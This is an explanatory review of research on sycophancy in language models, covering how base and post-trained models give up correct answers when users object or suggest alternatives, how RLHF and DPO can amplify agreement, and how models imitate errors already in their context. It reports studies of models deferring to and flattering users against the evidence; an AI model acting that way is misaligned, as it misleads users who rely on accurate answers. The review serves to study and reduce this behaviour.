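Yao and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends both on how strongly the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held the answer to begin with, so a count of changes doesn't separate the two.

Researchers distinguish two effects of a user's sentence that names an answer, a push and a flip. They define the gap as the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the user's answer. They measure it on the question alone and again with the user's sentence added. The push is how much the gap shrinks. A flip occurs when the user's answer becomes the model's most probable one.

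Suppose a model favors the right answer over the wrong one by a log-odds gap of 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If a user's suggestion lowers the gap by 1.5, to −0.5, the wrong answer becomes more likely. Another model starts with a gap of 4, or odds of 55 to 1. A suggestion that lowers its gap by 3 leaves a gap of 1, so it still answers correctly. Counting only changed answers makes the second model look resistant, although the user shifted its gap twice as far.

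Yao and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so there are four base models. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets. The researchers put one of 40 sentences before each question, such as a guess by the user or a statement from a professor, and recorded the probability of each answer letter at the point where the model would answer. With a few exceptions among the base models, the letter a model then wrote matched the most probable letter at least 98.5% of the time.

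Post-training made the models much firmer in their answers. The typical gap between a model's most likely answer and its second most likely grew by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy on the MMLU exam questions changed by only a few points. In the released models, the median probability of the most likely answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Post-training mattered more than size, since a Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters was less firm than the post-trained version with 8 billion.

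The sentence "I think the answer is X" shifted a model toward X by similar amounts across questions, varying by at most a factor of two or three between those where the model least and most strongly favored its original answer. The original answer's lead over X varied far more, so it largely determined which answers flipped. In this single-turn test, the post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, even though the user's sentence shifted them at least as much.

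Post-training masked the model's tendency to agree with the user. The model changes its answer less often, but the user's view still influences it as much as before, and the effect reappears when the model is less sure of its answer. A model that strongly favors a wrong answer also resists a user who is trying to correct it, and a count of changed answers doesn't measure this.

### What base models already defer to

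All four base models moved further towards agreeing with a professor who specialises in the topic than with a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues chose ten such pairs of sentences and checked whether each released model ranked each pair in the same order as its base model. The order matched in 196 of 200 cases across five lineages and four datasets, so the ranking comes from pretraining.

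It's less clear that the base models were judging credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so much of the effect comes simply from a letter appearing in the text. The unreliable stranger's statement had about as much effect as that bare mention in the base models, and less only in post-trained models. A user who insisted on an answer generally had more influence than a professor who stated one. As the Qwen2.5 base models increased in size, the professor's statement went from having less influence than a user's plain opinion to having more.

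The effect of post-training on the strength of deference varied by lineage. After post-training, the professor and the user each pushed OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral two to four units more than a bare mention did, compared with about one unit more in the base models. In both lineages that start from Llama 3.1, this difference stayed close to its base-model level.

Whether deference passes the tests for a habit rewarded in pretraining depends on the setting. The base models defer, and a stated answer helps predict the text that follows, although Yao and colleagues didn't measure the loss on ordinary text. An assistant should give some weight to a specialist's opinion, but not to an answer letter merely because someone mentioned it.

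In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about flips. They tested five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. In four of the families, the base model flipped on 0.2% to 4% as many items as the post-trained model. In OLMo 2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

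Some of this disagreement comes from the cues, since only one of the seven explicitly suggests an answer. That cue also had the clearest effect on the base models' activations. Gupta and colleagues used probes to predict, from a base model's activations, which items its post-trained version would flip on. Adding the suggestion to the prompt improved the probes' score by 0.17, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as before, while five of the other cues improved it by 0.03 on average. So the base models register a stated answer, as Yao and colleagues also found. But the two groups used several of the same models and both read a single answer letter, and the difference in their flip counts is still unexplained.

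Qwen2.5 was the exception in Gupta and colleagues' results. Its base model flipped on 5,580 items, and its post-trained version flipped on about 3,680. Qwen's developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the exception, though they couldn't test it.

### Giving way to an objection

After the model had answered, Yao and colleagues also sent it the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and names no other answer. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter, which left three base models they could measure. These three mostly kept their answers. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions into fifths by the model's initial lead. Except for Qwen2.5 in the two fifths with the smallest leads, the base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in each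 fifth, and almost none in the fifth with the largest leads. On a separate dataset with only two options per question, base models changed their answers more often.

The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of them. Even among the fifth of answers they held most firmly, the models gave up between 6% and 52%. At equal firmness, every post-trained checkpoint gave up answers more often than its base model, and this increase was already visible after SFT. The effect of later training depended on the developer's methods. Preference training reduced the habit in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 the habit grew at each stage.

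Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. The sentence "I think the answer is X" flipped between 12% and 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it was a reply to the model's answer. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers, at every stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would change a loose answer more readily than a firm one.

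However, their conclusion that models give way equally often regardless of how firm their answers are is too broad. It held for most of the models when the user named an alternative, but when the user objected without naming one, all of them gave way less often on firmer answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct did so even when the user named an alternative, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

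Base models sometimes change their answers under pushback too. When the user named an alternative, the Llama 3.1 base model changed about half of its answers, however strongly it had first favored them. Yao and colleagues also cite a study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge.

### Three open pipelines, stage by stage

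*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the common belief that preference training causes sycophancy. It used three benchmarks to compare published checkpoints from each training stage of three small models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

- SycEval starts from a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question and measures how often the model changes to a wrong one after the user argues back.
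- The opinion test uses the biographies by Perez and colleagues, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers social behaviour in open-ended advice, such as validating a user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise.

Scores in the table are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models were also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

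| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
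| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3.

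The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training in at least one case. In the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points (36%) came from preference training. A ratio of the two scores makes this share look smaller because both scores include the 50% that a neutral model would get.

The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions came during OLMo 3's final reinforcement learning, which raised it by 11.7 points, more than SFT and preference training combined. A reward that only checks answers can still make a habit more common, as with the compliments in the earlier mathematics example, but Yang and colleagues did not trace the cause of this increase.

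Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had its clearest effect on social behaviour. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply in all three model families. Accepting the user's framing was already common in the base models and changed less. Within this one benchmark, some forms of agreement therefore come from pretraining and others from the example assistant responses used in SFT.

Yang and colleagues looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly training examples aligned with it. Individual supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples scored about as high as preference examples, with some variation between model families. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

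This evidence is suggestive at most. The top datasets contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Developers had also used other companies' assistants to write much of the SFT text. Those assistants had already had preference training, which may have influenced the new models through that text.

### Why base models hold in one study and give way in another

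On SycEval, base models gave up between 59% and 78% of their correct answers. Under the bare objection used by Yao and colleagues, they mostly gave up less than 20%. Both studies tested the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters, which Tülu 3 starts from. It gave up 59% of its correct answers on SycEval and at most 20% under the bare objection. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the studies' methods.

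Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write four increasingly forceful rebuttals: a simple contradiction, an appeal to authority, a justification and a citation. The later ones also place an argument for a wrong answer in the context, and base models already defer to claims in their context. SycEval therefore measures a mixture of deference to those claims and giving way to the user's objection. Results from the Llama 3.1 base model support this reading, since it kept most of its answers when the user only objected but dropped about half when the user named an alternative.

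Results also depend on how the answers are scored. Yao and colleagues read one letter on a multiple-choice question, while Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had another model judge the text. A base model asked to revisit a mathematics problem may make a new mistake or drift off topic without deferring to the user. Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers, but a coherent mistake would still count as sycophancy. The simplest check is a neutral follow-up such as "Please give your final answer", which Yao and colleagues included for reference. If a base model often changes its answer after this too, the user's objection isn't the cause.

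These differences explain most of the disagreement about base models. They also mean that the drop in SycEval scores after SFT is not good evidence that SFT reduces sycophancy. SFT teaches a model to answer coherently and makes it firmer, and either change could lower the score even if the model becomes more likely to give in to an objection that offers no argument.

The one-letter method provides little evidence about models that reason before they answer, and its conversations end after one objection. But it shows that base models can keep an answer under social pressure alone, which is hard to establish by judging free-text answers.

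### When preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the opposing case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and then rescales, where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The starting probabilities come from the model that enters preference training, usually after SFT.

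Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of exp(R/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. After training, the probability of agreeing is

p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

and subtracting p gives the change:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀].

Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues state more generally that training increases any behaviour that has a positive covariance with exp(R/β) across the starting model's answers. With a strong anchor, whether agreement grows depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With a weak anchor, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can raise m₁ above m₀, so agreement can grow even when correcting answers have the higher average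 reward.

The size of the effect depends on the starting model through the factor p(1 − p). If the model almost never or almost always agrees with the false belief, there is little variation for the reward to select from.

| Agreement before training | After, if m₁/m₀ = 1/3 | After, if m₁/m₀ = 3 | After, if m₁/m₀ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 91% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 44% | 88% | over 99.9% |
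| 99% | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Shapira and colleagues say that the amplification is effectively eliminated when the starting model is confident in its knowledge. But the last column shows that even a 1% tendency to agree can become dominant if the anchor is weak enough or the reward difference is large enough.

The reward model favours agreement if the average log-odds of people preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. This can differ from which answer people prefer more often. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins most comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction.

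Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

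The 30 to 40% figure is approximate, because the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, while the theorem concerns the answers a model would give without such instructions. The figure also means that the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The theorem therefore fits the mixed results of Yang and colleagues quite well, since it predicts that the tendency to agree will grow on some prompts and shrink on others. It does not explain where the starting tendency came from.

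### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. They used 1,000 exam questions that all the models in the study first answered correctly, then responded to each answer with one of 11 objections. The 7-billion-parameter model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left the rate about the same.

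In SycEval, the score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%, probably because SycEval puts stronger pressure on the model. If several detailed arguments already overturn most of a model's answers, a change in how it responds to brief objections will barely affect the score. The studies agree more closely on Tülu 3, and all three that measured the effect of its official DPO stage found that it made the model slightly less likely to give way.

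Blank and colleagues traced the increase in OLMo 3 to how its developers made half of the preference data. In that half, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller. DPO trains a model to become more like the writer of the preferred answers and less like the writer of the rejected ones, and it made OLMo 3 give in more often even though the answers contained no examples of this behaviour.

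Blank and colleagues tested the explanation by training 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. With the original teachers, the model yielded to the user 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the weaker model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%, far below the SFT checkpoint's.

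Nothing in the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 examples, or 0.004%, involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't abandon a right answer in any of them. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with users about equally often. When just one of the two endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy didn't reduce it.

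Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy that arises because people or reward models favour agreement. Here, DPO made the model give way more even though the preference labels mostly favoured correcting the user. Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the weaker model mattered. Six other training methods that use such a contrast raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

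Blank and colleagues didn't test a base model, so their results can't show whether DPO strengthened a tendency from pretraining or taught a new one. Attributing sycophancy to preference training in general is too broad, because the effect depended on the data. Preference training more than doubled sycophancy with OLMo 3's data but didn't increase it with Tülu 3's. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data with the two Qwen3 teachers, the model's sycophancy more than doubled too.

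### Training against agreement

Developers can train against the habit. Wei and colleagues made prompts in which a user agrees or disagrees with a simple claim, such as that a film review is positive. The right answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. They removed claims that the model couldn't judge on its own, because those would only teach it to guess. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, their instruction-tuned PaLM models repeated users' opinions on contested questions 4.7 to 10.0% less often.

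The improvement extended to arithmetic, which the new training data didn't cover. Before the fine-tuning, the models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but tended to accept them if the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected them almost every time. The smallest began to agree with every false sum, whether or not the user had given an opinion.

These results show that the habit was suppressed, but Wei and colleagues didn't test whether it returned with further training. Results from SmolLM3 are some evidence that it can. The model's SycEval score fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after mid-training, then rose to 53.4% after SFT.

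Preference training can also undo earlier progress in a released product. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to ChatGPT because of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributes such regressions to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents amplification on a given prompt is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. It cancels the advantage that the reward gives to agreement, so the model agrees as often as it did before preference training. If it agreed 70% of the time after SFT, it would still agree 70% of the time. Lowering that rate would take a larger penalty and a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Agreement is difficult to detect when users only imply what they believe.

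## Continuing the errors already in the context

A language model can also imitate mistakes that no user has asserted, including its own from a few lines earlier. Error imitation is the tendency to make a kind of mistake more often when the context already contains mistakes of that kind. For example, if a model keeping a running total of a hundred entries gets the total wrong at entry 20, error imitation makes a new mistake at entry 30 more likely, even though the addition there is no harder.

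Long tasks also go wrong for other reasons. If a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, its chance of getting all t steps right is p^t. At p = 0.99, it fails a 69-step task about half the time, even though it is as reliable at the last step as at the first. A model may also become less accurate as the text grows longer, even when everything in it is correct. Deference to a user's wrong claim is a separate effect, because it depends on someone vouching for the claim. To isolate error imitation, an experiment has to keep the length of the text fixed and change only the errors in it.

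### Why prediction rewards it

Errors in a text are evidence about how error-prone its author is. Suppose half the authors in the training text make errors in 2% of steps and the other half in 30%. After reading ten steps of a new document, a model can use Bayes' rule to infer which kind of author probably wrote it, and therefore how likely the next step is to be wrong.

| Errors in the first ten steps | Probability of a careless author | Chance of an error at step eleven |
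|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 42% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 29.9% |

After three errors, a model that still predicted a 2% chance of error, as it would for a careful author, would have an average loss 0.57 nats higher at step eleven than one that predicted 29.9%. Training on prediction therefore favors a model that assigns a higher probability to errors after earlier ones. The model computes its predictions the same way when it writes the text itself, so one error makes it continue as a more careless author would, which produces further errors.

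The reward also depends on what usually follows an error in published text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that people who notice a mistake while writing an article delete it. Web pages therefore contain many unnoticed errors but few that the author corrects in the next sentence.

An early measurement comes from computer code. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, took 100,000 Python functions from public repositories and gave each model the file up to the point where the function's body begins. The models belonged to the CodeGen family, which had learned only to predict text and code. A checking program then looked for errors in a million completions per model without running them. These are the rates for the model with 2 billion parameters:

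| Error | Rate if the context has the same error | Rate if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that nothing defines | 26.3% | 3.4% | 8 |
| Variable that nothing uses | 14.1% | 1.7% | 8 |
| Name redefined before any use | 2.4% | 0.12% | 21 |
| Local variable used before it has a value | 7.0% | 0.06% | 109 |
| Formatted string with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 0.10% | 216 |

These figures suggest that base models have the habit, but they are correlations in real files, and some of the files may differ in other ways. For instance, a file may rely on names that the surrounding software supplies, and the checker would then flag both the programmer's code and a completion that correctly used those names. The largest ratios are also for errors that are otherwise very rare. Depending on the type of error, only 1% to 35% of the completions with an error followed a context with the same error,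 so most of the models' errors had some other source.

The comparison also leaves out how often the programmers repeated their own errors in the function bodies that the models had to write. That rate would settle the loss test, because if it matched the models' rate, the models were just predicting well.

### Editing a model's own history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which only the length and the errors vary. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one error doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

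All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the runs went on. The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns when they had only one of these tasks, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

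To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length alone. Adding errors lowered accuracy further at the same conversation length. They call this further drop the self-conditioning effect.

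Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, but they still lost accuracy as the error rate in the history rose. We would expect this loss from the prediction account, since a larger model is better at working out from the context what kind of text it is continuing.

The effect disappeared in models that think before they answer. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, acquired through reinforcement learning, in which they write out their reasoning first. The software removes this reasoning from the conversation before the next turn. With thinking switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

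Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue the context and more inclined to get the task right. Or the models may avoid the effect because they work out each turn afresh; in the reasoning the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse as errors accumulated, but this doesn't decide between the explanations, because those models lacked the reinforcement learning and also had their earlier reasoning in their context.

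### When the error is a wrong solution

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that thinking before answering often fails to protect a model from errors in its context. They tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model first attempted the problems without help. It then tried them again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt, labelled as drafts, and instructions to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and give a correct solution. The drafts came from three of the strongest open models on each task, and the researchers kept only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

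Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table gives results for ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last two columns come from follow-up experiments that left out the proprietary models.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, not told to check it | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 17.5% |
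| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 43.8% | 48.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | – | – |

The set has only ten problems, so one problem can shift a score by ten points, even though each model answered every problem 16 times. The fall in GPT-OSS-20B's score is real, because it also appears on three other sets of competition problems, but most of it seems to come from the instruction to check the draft. Averaged over the four sets, the model solved 51% of the problems without a draft, 18% when told to check a wrong draft, and 40% when given the wrong draft without being told to check it. GPT-OSS-120B did even worse on all four sets when the prompt said that the draft was wrong. Something about the checking task itself appears to disrupt these two models in mathematics,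 so their largest losses are poor evidence of imitation.

Qwen3-32B's and Nemotron-32B's scores on the AIME problems fell about as much without the instruction, so the instruction doesn't explain their drop. The extra length of the prompt isn't the cause either, because a correct draft raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the same problems from 52% to 73%.

With one wrong draft in the context, GPT-5's score hardly changed on two of the four sets and fell by about six points on the other two.

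### How close the new answers stay to the old ones

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether models reuse the reasoning in a wrong draft. The player gets four whole numbers and must make 24 from them using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with each number used once. Each formula forms a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two formulas is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. Given 4, 4, 6 and 8, for example, a draft might contain (6 + 4) × (8 − 4), which equals 40. Relabelling two operations gives (6 − 4) × (8 + 4), which equals 24, so the distance is 2.

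After reading a wrong draft, models gave answers closer to that draft than their answers to the same puzzle without it. This remained true after the researchers removed a line in the prompt that allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft.

Wrong drafts lowered the share of puzzles Qwen3-32B solved from 78% without a draft to 43% with one and 25% with two. This drop shows harm, whereas a short distance shows influence but not necessarily harm, since the correct answer in the example is only two changes away from the wrong one.

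Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the models had failed to notice that the drafts were wrong. They put the word "incorrect" in capitals throughout the prompt and told the models not to copy the final answer. In 42 of 48 comparisons, covering six open models on eight tasks, the model still scored lower than it did with no draft. The structural similarity in the Game of 24 also persisted.

However, the label helped some models a great deal. On seven of the eight tasks, it removed more than half of Nemotron-32B's loss. On the eighth, a general-knowledge test, the model did better than it had without a draft. That test is multiple-choice, so learning that one answer is wrong leaves fewer to choose from.

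The results also varied when the models found the error themselves. In runs where Nemotron-32B declared the draft incorrect, it solved 93% of the AIME problems, more than it did without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved only 29% in such runs. These figures probably make the models look better than they are, because a model that spots the error is also likely to understand the problem.

The effect can build up when a model revises its own work. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own latest solution, and its accuracy declined from round to round. When they instead sampled independent solutions and took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of samples.

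### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies tested Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, the models were unaffected by wrong totals but were affected by wrong solutions, most likely because the two studies measure different things. In the running-sum task, the earlier errors are bare numbers, and the current turn needs a new lookup and a new addition. An affected model makes a new mistake, so the task measures whether earlier errors make a model more error-prone in general. A wrong draft is a full argument about the same problem the model has to solve. The model can go wrong by accepting that argument or reusing part of its approach, without becoming more error-prone in general.

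The prompts differ in the same direction. Thinking models in the running-sum task could ignore their old answers, and apparently did. The prompts with drafts told models to study them, and many of the drafts came from other models, so part of the drop may be closer to a model being persuaded by another's argument than to a model continuing its own errors.

The results suggest that thinking protects a model much better from errors it doesn't need to consult than from a plausible argument about the question it is answering. Giving the models wrong drafts for unrelated problems would test this. If the losses came from general carelessness, they should remain even with unrelated drafts.

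A software agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by acting and reading the results, can run into both kinds of error. Its context fills with its own failed attempts, many at the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read a published collection of failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures in GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% in ALFWorld (a simulated household).

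Those percentages are rough because the sample contains only failures, the researchers judged each case by hand, and they included runs in which the agent repeated one action endlessly. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is just as hard the second time, even if the first mistake had no influence. To rule that out, researchers would have to edit the context as in the running-sum task, restarting the agent from the same situation with the earlier mistakes removed from its record.

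### Taking the errors out of the text

If errors in the context cause more errors, deleting them should help. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running-sum task in the context, and Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for much longer. This works because the task requires only the last total from earlier turns. Asking models to re-check their total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled the context, and Qwen3 models often checked incorrectly.

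To reduce the influence of wrong drafts, Cheng and colleagues had the model plan a solution without seeing the draft, then copy only the draft steps that seemed correct and fitted the plan. On hard science questions, this filtering raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 17% to 44%, close to the 47% it scored without a draft. Asking the model to rewrite the draft instead raised the score to only 33%, perhaps because the model was still following the draft. Filtering didn't restore the full score in every case, and it at least doubles the cost of running the model.

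### Training a model to recover

Cheng and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In the examples with a wrong draft, the model finds the error and then starts over with a solution it had written without seeing any draft. In the examples with a correct draft, it confirms the draft and reuses its answer.

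This fallback training raised the score with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three sets. It also lowered the score with a correct draft. On the same AIME problems, that score fell from 73% to 51%, almost exactly what the original model achieved with no draft, and it fell by similar amounts on the other sets. The training had largely taught the model to solve problems without using the draft, even when the draft was correct.

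Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to correct their own mistakes. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted errors into a fifth of the solutions and followed each one with a remark that it was a mistake, then the correct step. They left the errors out of the loss so that the models would learn to correct errors without learning to write them.

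The gains were small, under 5 points in multiplication and about 10 points in Sudoku for two of the three models. The models learned to catch the inserted errors but often missed natural ones, which Wu and colleagues collected from versions of the same models trained on clean solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, it flagged 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

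The artificial errors looked realistic. For multiplication, the program that inserted them could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly, but it couldn't reproduce the connection between an error and the place where it occurs. A model makes a natural error where its own calculation favours the wrong answer, so it is likely to favour that answer again when it repeats the calculation as a check. An error inserted at random usually falls where the model would have been right, so the model's own prediction reveals the error.

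Wu and colleagues conclude that a model has to practise on its own errors, and that this helps explain why reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own attempts, has been so effective at producing self-correction. They didn't run reinforcement learning, so they did not test this explanation. In the one direct comparison with wrong drafts, however, reinforcement learning helped little. Cheng and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B with a reward for correct final answers, and the model's scores with a wrong draft rose by only 2 to 5 points, no more than fallback training achieved on any of the four sets. This is one run on a model that had already learned to reason, but it shows that rewarding correct answers doesn't automatically teach a model to abandon a wrong draft.

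Pretraining can teach models to correct their errors if the text contains corrections. Ye and colleagues pretrained small models on artificial school mathematics problems in which up to half of the solution steps began with a false start, followed immediately by a marker for going back and then the right step. On problems longer than any in training, accuracy rose to 94%, from 78% for a model trained on the same amount of error-free text. The models didn't learn to make false starts themselves, except to some extent at the highest error rate. Models trained on data with false starts in a fifth of the steps went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

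So the objective doesn't favour continuing errors as such. It favours whatever usually comes after an error in the training text.

The ability to correct errors was hard to add after pretraining. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on the same text with corrections, using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Accuracy hardly improved. Training all the parameters worked, but it took about as much text as the pretraining had. Detecting errors was much easier. A small addition to the error-free model predicted with 99% accuracy whether a step was ready to compute, though it detected only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually made.

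### What thinking does to the habit

The Qwen3 results are the best evidence on whether later training removes error imitation. The same model continues errors with thinking off and resists them with thinking on. The parameters are the same in both modes, so thinking masks the habit without removing it. The model may be copying errors from the prompt, but such copying counts as error imitation.

It is less certain how thinking masks the influence of earlier errors. The answer now follows several hundred tokens of new, mostly correct reasoning, which may outweigh the old errors as evidence of how accurate the text is. Alternatively, the model may not use the old answers at all. Both explanations fit the running-sum results, and both allow the influence to return when the reasoning has to engage with a wrong solution. Measuring which parts of the context the answer depends on would help to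 distinguish them.

It is also unclear how much post-training changes the habit when a model answers directly. Sinha and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested only post-trained models, and the CodeGen results have no post-trained counterpart. Comparing base and post-trained versions of a model on the same edited histories would show whether post-training weakens the habit.

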